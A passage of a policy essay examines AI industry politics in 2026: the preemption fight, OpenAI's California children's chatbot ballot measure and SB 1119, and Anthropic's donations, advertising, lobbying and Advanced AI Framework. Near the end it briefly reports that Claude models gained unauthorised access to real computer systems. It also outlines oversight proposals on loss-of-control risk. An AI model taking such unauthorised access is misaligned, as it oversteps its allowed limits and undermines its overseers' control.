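Opponents of preemption mainly object to removing state safeguards before Congress has replaced them. More than 250 state lawmakers made this argument in 2026, as the attorneys general had the year before. Bores told CNBC that he supported an eventual federal standard and that the dispute was over whether to stop states from regulating in the meantime. The January signatories answered that existing laws and federal agencies would still apply. General laws against fraud or discrimination would survive, but they don't require a developer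 to publish a safety plan or report a dangerous incident.

The House draft met part of this objection by including federal rules, and its critics turned to what states would lose. The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objects more specifically to the line between development and use. A developer chooses the training data and safety techniques, so it is the one that can fix a biased or dangerous model. If an employer bought a hiring tool that rejects older applicants, a state could still penalise the employer under the draft, but might be unable to make the developer fix the tool.

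A time limit makes preemption less risky because states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing more. Three years is still a long time in AI, since ChatGPT was released only in late 2022.

Congress had still not settled the question at the end of November 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had signed the January letter with Build American AI, was still calling for one national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since the previous December. Legislators were considering a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. A floor would protect people in states that have passed no AI laws without weakening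 other states' laws. It would not give companies the single rule that Build American AI advertised, because states could still add their own requirements.

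## OpenAI's California ballot measure on children and chatbots

OpenAI took a more specific proposal to Californians than Build American AI, which asked the public to support a national rule but said little about what it would require. In December 2025 OpenAI filed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, and a month later it merged this with a stricter measure from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology. The sponsors suspended the joint measure in February 2026, before it reached voters. The legislature wrote a law instead, which OpenAI endorsed about two weeks before the governor signed it.

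### A veto and two rival measures

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on children and chatbots and vetoed a stronger one. The bill he signed, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and try to prevent sexually explicit content. General-purpose products such as ChatGPT can fall within the definition, according to *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

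The vetoed bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence or having sexually explicit conversations. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, according to Newsday. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that Common Sense Media sponsored the bill and that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it. Industry groups argued that it would take away useful tools such as AI tutors.

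Newsom said the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. His concern had some basis, because no developer could guarantee that a general-purpose chatbot would never produce a harmful reply, so "foreseeably capable" might have covered nearly all such chatbots. In Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, chief executive James Steyer blamed the veto on "tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby."

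On 22 October Common Sense Media filed a ballot initiative that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. The initiative would also have banned smartphones during the school day. It would have required the state to assess AI products by risk and identify those "unacceptable" for children, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

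OpenAI filed its own initiative on 5 December. CalMatters reported that it largely repeated existing law, including SB 243's suicide protocol and three-hour reminders. Each initiative provided that the one with more "yes" votes would prevail, so a company could defeat a strict measure by winning more votes for a milder one, without persuading anyone to vote against the strict one. Critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative and said it was intended to defeat the stricter measure this way. The charge is plausible, since a measure that mostly restated the law would have added little protection for children.

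### What the merger changed

On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors announced that they would replace both initiatives with the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author and OpenAI as a supporter. The table compares the main terms of the three texts, as reported by Common Sense Media, Ballotpedia (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*) and Axios (*OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*).

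| Subject | Common Sense Media, October 2025 | OpenAI, December 2025 | Joint measure, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | No method reported | None reported | Companies must estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to under-18s |
| Audits | State assessment of AI products by risk | No audits reported, but developers must report their suicide protocols to the state | Independent audits, reported to the attorney general |
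| Companion chatbots | No access for minors to chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Minors keep access, but chatbots may not simulate romance, create emotional dependence or claim to be sentient |
| Advertising and data | No sale or sharing of minors' data without consent | None reported | No advertising aimed at children, and no sale or sharing of their data without parental consent |
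| Families' right to sue | Yes, with damages set by law | None reported | Enforcement by the attorney general instead |
| Changes by the legislature | Need voters' approval unless the text waives it | Need voters' approval unless the text waives it | Two-thirds vote, if consistent with the measure |

Common Sense Media gave up the ban on access, the school phone ban and the right to sue. The right to sue probably mattered most to OpenAI, which already faced several lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, had filed one. Under the joint measure, families would have depended on the attorney general to enforce the new rules.

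In return, Common Sense Media no longer faced a rival measure that could have cancelled its own. OpenAI also agreed to age checks, audits and a ban on child-targeted advertising. It also pledged $10 million to the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. The Gentle Light, which summarised press coverage of the merger, put the sum at "at least $10 million" and attributed it to two people familiar with the matter.

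OpenAI's Chris Lehane acknowledged that the company benefited, telling KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for "the societal license to be able to operate". He also hoped the measure would become a model for other states.

Steyer told reporters that he would rather the legislature passed a similar law quickly, which would "save us a lot of money from running a ballot initiative". The measure was therefore partly a way to pressure legislators.

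### How hard it would have been to amend

Reports differ on the joint measure's legal form. CalMatters called it a constitutional amendment, which would have needed 874,641 signatures to reach the ballot. Ballotpedia listed it as an ordinary statute needing 546,651, and LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* gave the same number in February. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, thought it was a constitutional amendment and objected that this would make the law unnecessarily hard to update.

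A two-thirds requirement is much easier to meet than the seven-eighths in Proposition 22, but harder than the simple majority an ordinary bill needs. John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), suspected that this was why OpenAI wanted a ballot measure. If new dangers appeared, he said, "We can't just come back and change this in a year or two."

Bennett may have overstated the difficulty. Child safety is popular with both parties, and the state Senate later passed the replacement bill 39–0. But legislators could have made only changes consistent with the measure, and a company could have argued in court that a stricter rule was inconsistent with it.

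Padilla also objected to bypassing the legislature, where hearings would let the public comment on the text before it became law. California's best-known bills on frontier AI, SB 1047 and SB 53, had gone through the legislature, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in a commentary on OpenAI's first initiative. Bennett complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, without the other child safety and consumer groups that had worked with him on legislation.

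### The February objections and the suspension

In early February CITED and another advocacy group, Tech Oversight California, circulated a letter to the legislators who oversee AI policy. The signatories warned that the measure would free AI companies from California's existing consumer protection laws, according to the copy posted by Common Cause (2026). They also objected that its definition of harm to children covered only "severe harms", which they thought would exclude much of the emotional distress that companion chatbots can cause.

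The complaint about existing law was more serious than the removal of the right to sue that had been in Common Sense Media's first draft. Creating no new right to sue would not have made families worse off, but exempting companies from existing consumer law would have. Such an exemption would also have given OpenAI something closer to the immunity that oil companies sought in the carbon dividend plan. Common Sense Media did not directly answer either point when KQED asked, and said instead that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, "whether it's passed by the voters or the legislature".

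The campaign stopped within days. On 12 February Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, issued a joint statement with Encode AI welcoming OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. Supporters had planned to start collecting signatures that month, so they collected them only briefly, if at all. According to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, the suspension followed a meeting between Common Sense Media and the measure's opponents, and the sponsors then began negotiating with the legislature.

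### The coalition and its funding

OpenAI also had a campaign organisation for the measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an investigation by the San Francisco Standard. According to a summary of the investigation on the blog of Mysterium VPN, a software company, three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition's political committee on 8 January, the day before the merger announcement. OpenAI supplied all of the coalition's money. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March, more than a month after the sponsors had suspended the ballot measure. By then its purpose was to influence legislation.

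The coalition asked child safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial". According to Mysterium VPN, a February flyer mentioned OpenAI's funding in fine print, but emails sent in March did not. Several recipients told the Standard that they had not known about OpenAI's role. One non-profit leader said the episode left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. Two of the coalition's 14 members resigned after learning that OpenAI was funding it. Fairplay had already declined to join, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*, which called the coalition a "front group".

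NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. This wording could also have misled television viewers into assuming that the coalition had existed independently before OpenAI became involved.

OpenAI had openly supported the ballot measure. Lehane had promoted it to reporters alongside Steyer, and the press had reported the $10 million pledge in January. But a small charity that received an email from a group with "parents" and "kids" in its name had no particular reason to connect the group with that news. By endorsing principles that few people would dispute, the charity would have helped OpenAI look like one member of a broad movement. Facebook had gained a similar advantage from American Edge's member organisations.

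OpenAI later spoke more openly about its role. In June it promised to argue for its policies in its own name, a standard the coalition's March emails would not have met. In August it reminded Newsom of its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act".

### The March letter and the case for compromise

On 18 March, the day after the coalition's debut, privacy, child safety and technology policy groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure completely instead of keeping it on hold. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, summarised three objections: the protections were too narrow, the measure limited families' ability to sue, and it would set a precedent for companies to write the rules on harms they were responsible for. The signatories argued that OpenAI's record should disqualify it from writing the rules, noting that at least seven families had sued the company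 over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

The objections to the measure's text are stronger than the objection to OpenAI's involvement. Common Sense Media had written the joint measure, companies negotiate over most laws that affect them, and OpenAI's record would not have made good terms worse. But OpenAI was being sued over the harms the measure addressed, which was a good reason to read the liability clauses with suspicion. Children Now, an advocacy group that later supported the replacement bill, told legislators that the measure contained "numerous loopholes" and "serious limitations on the ability to enforce the law".

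Supporters answered that a compromise would protect children sooner. AB 1064 had already failed, and Steyer said he would use any political tool that got him most of what he wanted. OpenAI's money would also have gone towards passing a law instead of blocking one. Bennett was puzzled that Common Sense Media had made concessions before negotiations with the legislature began, because advocates usually start with a very strong proposal and make concessions during those negotiations.

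The argument about speed also turned out to be wrong. Voters could not have approved the measure before November 2026, and Newsom signed the replacement in September. The threat of a ballot campaign may have hurried legislators, as Steyer had hoped, but they also had another reason to act, because Newsom had promised in his veto message to work with them on a new bill the following year.

### The law that replaced it

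Legislators introduced the replacement as two parallel bills, SB 1119 by Padilla and AB 2023 by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Steyer endorsed the effort on 26 March in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026). According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bills built on the framework of the ballot measure, with its age assurance, risk assessments, audits and limits on advertising. The version of SB 1119 that the committee considered on 1 July also went further in several ways:

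- Children who suffered actual harm, or parents on their behalf, could sue for damages, including punitive damages.
- Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.
- Children could spend at most an hour on one conversation and two hours a day in total, unless a parent changed the settings.
- Chatbots could not use information from a child's earlier conversations unless a parent agreed.

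The ballot measure would have stopped chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children, and the July version seems to have been weaker on this point. Several groups complained that SB 1119 lacked a clear ban on simulated intimacy or friendship, and the committee's staff suggested that Padilla consider adding one.

Business groups wanted to soften the bill. TechNet, a technology trade association, argued that the time limits made little sense for a general-purpose assistant that a 17-year-old might use for schoolwork. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said annual risk assessments and audits would impose disproportionate costs on small companies. The committee did not list OpenAI as a supporter or an opponent of the bill.

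In a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, OpenAI (2026) strongly supported SB 1119 and said the bill built on the company's earlier work, including the ballot measure. Three days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, made the endorsement public in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*. Both documents list provisions that OpenAI particularly liked, including age checks, audits and parental tools, but neither list includes lawsuits or fines. OpenAI also praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", which suggests that they had relaxed the July restrictions on the use of earlier conversations.

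OpenAI gave up little by supporting the bill, since it had passed the Senate unanimously and was at or near the end of the legislative process. The company was also well prepared for the new rules, because it had added parental controls and age prediction to ChatGPT over the previous year and had just launched a version for teenagers. A start-up would have to build much of this from scratch, so the law may help OpenAI against smaller competitors. But small companies' chatbots are no safer for vulnerable children, so exempting start-ups would have left a serious gap.

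OpenAI's record on children's safety legislation is better than ExxonMobil's on the carbon tax. OpenAI lobbied against AB 1064 and then filed a measure that changed very little, but it eventually supported a law with real obligations that would soon apply to its own product. It did so only after failing to get a version without a right to sue.

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The legislators who wrote it call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies could face legal liability if they fail to act.

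Most of the obligations were not yet in force in December 2026. The July version gave operators until 1 July 2027 to comply, and the attorney general until January 2028 to write the rules for audits, which would begin 180 days later. Because the law is an ordinary statute, legislators can still revise it before then by a simple majority.

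## Anthropic's advertising, in its own name and through Public First Action

OpenAI's ballot measure gave Californians a complete legal text to debate. Anthropic has also published detailed proposals, but its advertising has not focused on them. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which ran ads against preemption. In its own name, Anthropic sponsored political newsletters and made a television commercial on people's hopes and fears about AI.

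### The two donations

Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on 12 February, when Public First Action was still new. It cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The group would work with politicians of any party who shared four priorities:

- transparency rules that let the public see how frontier developers manage risks
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
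- export controls on AI chips
- targeted regulation of the most urgent dangers, which Anthropic identified as biological weapons and cyberattacks that use AI

Anthropic denied that these policies were for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, saying it wanted transparency rules to cover only the companies with the most powerful models. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that some members of Congress suspected otherwise. It quoted James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, who said that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Exempting small companies does not answer Lewis's objection, because Anthropic's main competitors are large. But a transparency rule would cost OpenAI or Google much more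 than Anthropic only if they had done less safety work, and in that case the public would have good reason to want the rule.

By 21 July, when Anthropic announced the second $20 million, it was calling transparency alone "insufficient". It now wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies for unsafe practices and ultimately slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) described the gift as the AI sector's latest attempt to gain influence while the federal government considered more oversight.

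Public First Action had other large donors by then. On 30 June it said it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February. Anthropic had therefore supplied at most a quarter of the money by the end of June, and at most about 40% after its second gift.

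These sums also changed the balance between the two sides. In February Anthropic could fairly complain that most of the organised money opposed AI rules. By October Public First Action claimed to have raised more than Leading the Future's super PACs had reported, though Leading the Future's network also had undisclosed money in Build American AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore plainly wrong to say that month that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as quoted in the Project On Government Oversight's investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

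### What the condition on the money does

Anthropic made both gifts on the condition that Public First Action spend the money only on public education and policy, and not use it to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

Anthropic did not mention this condition in its February announcement, where it wrote of helping to "mobilize people and politicians". The press took the gift as election money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) appeared the same day and described the group as a backer of congressional candidates. A week later the group's Democratic arm was spending on Alex Bores's campaign in Manhattan, and Earle reports that the group eventually gave $3 million to a committee supporting him.

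Public First Action can obey the condition and still do all this because it has other donors. It can spend Anthropic's money on staff, research and issue advertising, and give the other donors' money to the allied super PACs. Anthropic did not explain in its July announcement how the group keeps the money separate, and outsiders can't see the group's accounts.

Even with perfect bookkeeping, a restricted gift can increase a group's election spending. If the gift covers rent and issue ads, more of other donors' money is available for campaigns. The gift can also raise the amount that a 501(c)(4) group is allowed to spend on campaigns. Suppose for simplicity that elections could take up to half of a group's spending. A group with $60 million from unrestricted donors could then spend up to $30 million on elections. Another $40 million restricted to education would raise that limit to $50 million,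 all of which could come from the unrestricted money.

The condition would restrict Public First Action more if nearly all of the group's income came from Anthropic, because the group would then have little to spend on candidates. That may have been true in February, but it was not by the summer.

It is also unclear which ads count as influencing an election. The group's $15 million Republican project, which began four days before Anthropic announced its second gift, included ads featuring members of Congress (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). An ad that thanks a legislator for backing guardrails may help them win, but it is not express advocacy if it never mentions voting. Public First Action could treat such an ad as policy work and pay for it with Anthropic's money, or treat it as campaigning and use someone else's. Anthropic's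 published wording would allow a strict reading, since it refers to influencing elections and not just to asking for votes.

The condition binds only the company's donations. In April Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, a committee that gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and can each give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI regulation, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Like the much larger gift from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Amodei's raises the question of how separate a leader's money is from the company's.

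### The New Jersey ad and its sponsor

Public First Action began its campaign aimed at Representative Josh Gottheimer eleven days after Anthropic announced its first gift to the group. The New York Times expected the ads to run for several weeks and described them as one of several similar efforts around the country. The campaign cost $300,000, or 1.5% of that gift.

The ad urged viewers to tell Gottheimer to vote against a preemption bill. That request matched only half of one of Anthropic's four priorities. Anthropic would accept a federal law that replaced state laws if it were good enough, but a viewer in New Jersey would more likely have concluded that the sponsors wanted states to keep their powers permanently.

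The ad was about scams, while Anthropic wrote mostly about transparency, chips, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Scams are a real harm that viewers already understand, and state laws do address them. But the ad gave people a reason to oppose preemption that was not the main reason Anthropic, its best-known funder, paid for it.

The line about putting New Jersey families before "Big Tech's bottom line" would have sounded odd under an AI developer's name. Public First Action could defend it, since most of the industry's political money was on the other side of the preemption dispute. But the line presents the dispute as families against technology companies, when technology companies and their investors were on both sides. A viewer who knew about Anthropic's role could have taken that into account. Anthropic had announced its gift publicly, which the law did not require, so reporters could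 make the connection, but most people who see a thirty-second ad do not look up who funds the sponsor.

### Sponsorships in Washington newsletters

Anthropic ran gentler messages under its own name. In the second week of March 2026 it sponsored two political newsletters, Semafor's Flagship and The Hill's Morning Report, to publicise its support for schools. *Tech's Playbook*, an issue of The Media Tracker's newsletter on advertising in the news media, called these sponsorships "less of a product push" than a way of building trust and influence among Washington insiders. Meta did the same in five newsletters that week, promoting Instagram's accounts for teenagers.

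By mid-April, The Media Tracker had counted 11 newsletter sponsorships by Anthropic that month in outlets with a policy audience. On 13 April, Anthropic bought a takeover of Politico's home page, a format in which one advertiser dominates the page. The ad linked to a blog post about how AI was affecting the economy. The Media Tracker's *Anthropic's Approval Strategy* says the company had spent the previous few months promoting AI's contribution to science. It concludes that Anthropic saw public approval as "its own kind of currency" and was following a method that Meta, Google and Amazon had used.

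That is an outsider's guess at the motive, but the choice of outlets supports it. Congressional staff, officials and lobbyists read The Hill for work. Anthropic was not advertising its software to them, though some may also buy software for their offices. The company also had particular reasons to want allies in Washington that spring. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* reported that it was tripling its policy team and opening a permanent office in the city while under "intense scrutiny from the Trump administration".

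Facebook had used the same kind of space in 2021 to ask for updated internet regulations. Anthropic's spring sponsorships were about education, science and the economy, so they were not policy advertising in the strict sense, although policymakers were the obvious audience. They presented Anthropic as useful to schools and research but did not describe the rules it wanted.

### "There's hope in hard questions"

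Anthropic addressed the dangers of AI in a short film released on 9 July 2026. It combines still pictures, piano music and the voices of people asking questions, according to *Anthropic prompts hope for the future*, an article in the advertising trade publication shots. The film opens with a burning house. Someone asks, "Can AI be trusted?" over what looks like surveillance footage of software scanning faces in a crowd. Another voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took this as an obvious reference to the fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

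The film's early questions are about trust, control and what work would mean if AI took almost all the jobs, as Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* describes. About halfway through, the questions become more hopeful, and the film ends on the line "There's hope in hard questions".

Anthropic aired the film during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. Unlike the newsletter sponsorships, this placement was aimed at a mass audience, but it is unclear how many people saw the film or remembered who made it.

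The film also advertised a public consultation. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asked people to send in questions about jobs, families, science and the future of AI. It promised to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it took in response, and to admit where it fell short of its goals. It had already surveyed 52,000 Americans about their hopes and concerns in the first round of the Anthropic Public Record, questioned 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and held dozens of focus groups.

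Anthropic's website for the consultation, *There's hope in hard questions*, has recordings of people the company met on a tour of the United States. One of them, a substitute teacher called Kamille, waited six years to be diagnosed with a chronic illness and asks whether AI could make diagnosis quicker. Like the film, the website mixes worries about AI with questions that invite a favourable answer.

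### Image-making or information

Reactions to the film were mixed, according to TechRadar's *I thought it was satire*, whose title comes from a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One widely shared post mocked the idea of answering the question of how to stop a dangerous superintelligence with half a second of gravestones. Landymore accused Anthropic of "putting on its most concerned face" to persuade people that it was the good company in the industry.

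The film is open to a serious objection, even though Altman runs a competitor and his mockery proves little. The film turns the risk of catastrophe into a reason to like the company that mentions it. Viewers hear a frightening question and then see the name of a firm that seems worried about it. The firm has not had to promise anything specific, and it goes on building the technology. Viewers may come away feeling that someone responsible is in charge, although the danger has not changed.

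Anthropic already had a policy answer to the question about brakes, for example, which was that governments should be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. It said so when it announced its second donation, less than two weeks after the film, but neither the film nor the announcement that accompanied it proposed this. That announcement instead cited Anthropic's own safety research, its new research institute and the trust that oversees its public benefit mission. A list of the company's internal bodies is not very reassuring to someone who wonders who could stop an AI company.

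There is also a good case for the film. Few companies buy airtime during a World Cup to suggest that their product might be dangerous, and people who never read about AI policy may have heard these questions for the first time. If the film worked like the ExxonMobil advertorial in the controlled experiment described earlier, it did more to draw attention to the risks than to improve the company's image. But that experiment used a newspaper column on a different subject, so it is only weak evidence about the film.

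Anthropic also published survey results unflattering to its industry, reporting that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of people chose legal liability for companies that cause harm, and 44% chose putting safety before growth. A company interested only in its reputation could have withheld these figures, which are also useful to legislators who want stricter rules than Anthropic does.

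The consultation will be more useful than the film if Anthropic keeps its promise to report what it did about the questions, including where it failed. Plain disclosure of problems is even more informative. Three weeks after the film came out, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. People could learn more about whether AI can be trusted from that report than from the film.

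Amodei has expressed doubts about this kind of advertising. In August he wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He did not think a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would win that trust back, and he called the claim that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive. His criticism applies only partly to the film that opens with a house on fire, but it fits the spring campaign about AI and science better.

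### The proposal missing from the ads

The New Jersey ad opposed preemption, while the sponsorships and the film built goodwill. None of them contained an appeal for public support of the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic's published proposals for regulating frontier developers. Anthropic promoted the Framework in unpaid posts and essays, such as the announcement of its second donation, where it called it "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date".

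There are practical reasons for this. A thirty-second advertisement has time to ask for a vote against a bill, but not to explain independent evaluation of AI models. It is also easier for people to call a legislator about an existing bill than about a company's plan. Some of the second donation may still pay for advertising about the Framework, since Anthropic presented the Framework as the kind of policy the donation was meant to advance.

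Unlike Build American AI, Anthropic has published its terms, so viewers can find out what it wants. But Anthropic can't treat a favourable response to its ads as support for the Framework, because someone who called Gottheimer about scams or liked the film has not expressed an opinion on when a government should be able to block an AI model.

### How the advertising money compares with lobbying

In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on federal lobbying. It spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) pointed out that the company spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

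| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, February and July 2026 | $40 million |
| Public First Action's New Jersey campaign, February 2026 | $0.3 million |
| Anthropic's federal lobbying, all of 2025 | $3.1 million |
| Anthropic's federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | $3.53 million |

The two gifts totaled about six times what Anthropic had spent on federal lobbying over the previous year and a half. Anthropic's lobbying totals exclude the gifts because it reports under the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which cover contact with officials and the work behind it but not appeals to the public. The comparison is loose because lobbyists are much cheaper than television, and because Public First Action will not spend all the money on advertising and may take years to spend it.

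Anthropic still spent modestly on lobbying compared with the largest technology companies. In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, while OpenAI spent $1.2 million. Spending kept rising in the third quarter. By POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second.

ExxonMobil, by contrast, spent so much more on lobbying than on the campaign for a carbon tax that its pledge to the campaign looked like a gesture. Anthropic gave $40 million. A company that wanted only a talking point could have given much less, so the size of the gifts is evidence that Anthropic wants the public debate to change. But it doesn't show what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for in private.

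Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists more than a dozen pieces of legislation. Several concern exports of AI chips, which matches what the company says in public. Others cover children's online safety, AI's effect on jobs and military use of AI. Anthropic also lobbied on matters affecting its own business, such as government procurement. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company and its models went offline, which gave its lobbyists an urgent problem to solve.

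The filing does not list the Great American AI Act, the June House draft on preemption. Anthropic's lobbyists may well have discussed it, because the filing also has broad entries for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and AI "Oversight", either of which could cover a meeting about preemption or the Framework. A reader can't tell from these entries which changes Anthropic asked for.

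## Anthropic's published proposals and its leaked draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Lobbying reports rarely reveal what a company asks legislators for, but the leak let readers compare the bill with the Advanced AI Framework, the proposals Anthropic had published in June. The two had the same general design, though the bill was weaker on several points, above all on preemption and the power to stop a dangerous model.

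### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic released the Framework together with a paper on workers and the economy. In *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Constantin (2026) called the safety proposals "the more aggressive of the two". Anthropic (2026) wrote them mainly for the US federal government and admitted it was more confident about some parts than others.

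The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ basic calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds would exempt start-ups, but also a well-funded newcomer that had little revenue and spent $900 million a year on research and development, even if its model was as dangerous as any other. Anthropic recognized that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggested adding a test based on capabilities later.

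Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results with each major release and a broader risk report at least every six months. They would also have to report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and these reports would be exempt from public records laws. Secrecy makes sense for a report that describes a security hole, but exempting all incident reports would leave outsiders to depend mostly on the published risk reports, and companies could remove trade secrets from those.

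Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough." Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator and give it unredacted reports and access to the developer's most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions. Anthropic recognized that companies might choose the least demanding evaluators, which it called "evaluator shopping." It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random, and that developers could pay for them through a common fund.

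Developers would have to protect their models against theft by outsiders and their own staff, and regularly test those defences by trying to break in. The agency could seek fines from companies that skipped evaluations or failed to report incidents. The fines would rise with repeated violations and a company's global revenue.

In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the page that introduced the Framework, the company called for government authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". The Framework itself is less definite, because Anthropic listed several ways of doing this without choosing one. In the stronger version, an agency could itself ban a company from releasing further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. It could do so for any of these reasons:

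- The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe.

In a more cautious version, the agency could only sue, and a court would decide. Anthropic suggested that emergency measures might take effect before the ruling and lapse if the court did not uphold them.

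The Framework is firmer on preemption. Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law unless it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the Framework. Even then, the federal law should override state rules only on the specific matters it covers, with any ambiguity resolved in favour of the states. Companies that obeyed the federal law could still be sued under state law.

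Anthropic would have less to change than some of its competitors. It says on its policy page that it already publishes a safety policy and submits its models to government testers in the United States and Britain before release. The second half of the Framework would require even less of AI developers. It proposes better public defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping water utilities secure their computers, and most of that work would fall to governments and other industries.

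### Who wrote the draft bill

Politico first reported the draft bill on 16 October 2026, citing three anonymous people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework".

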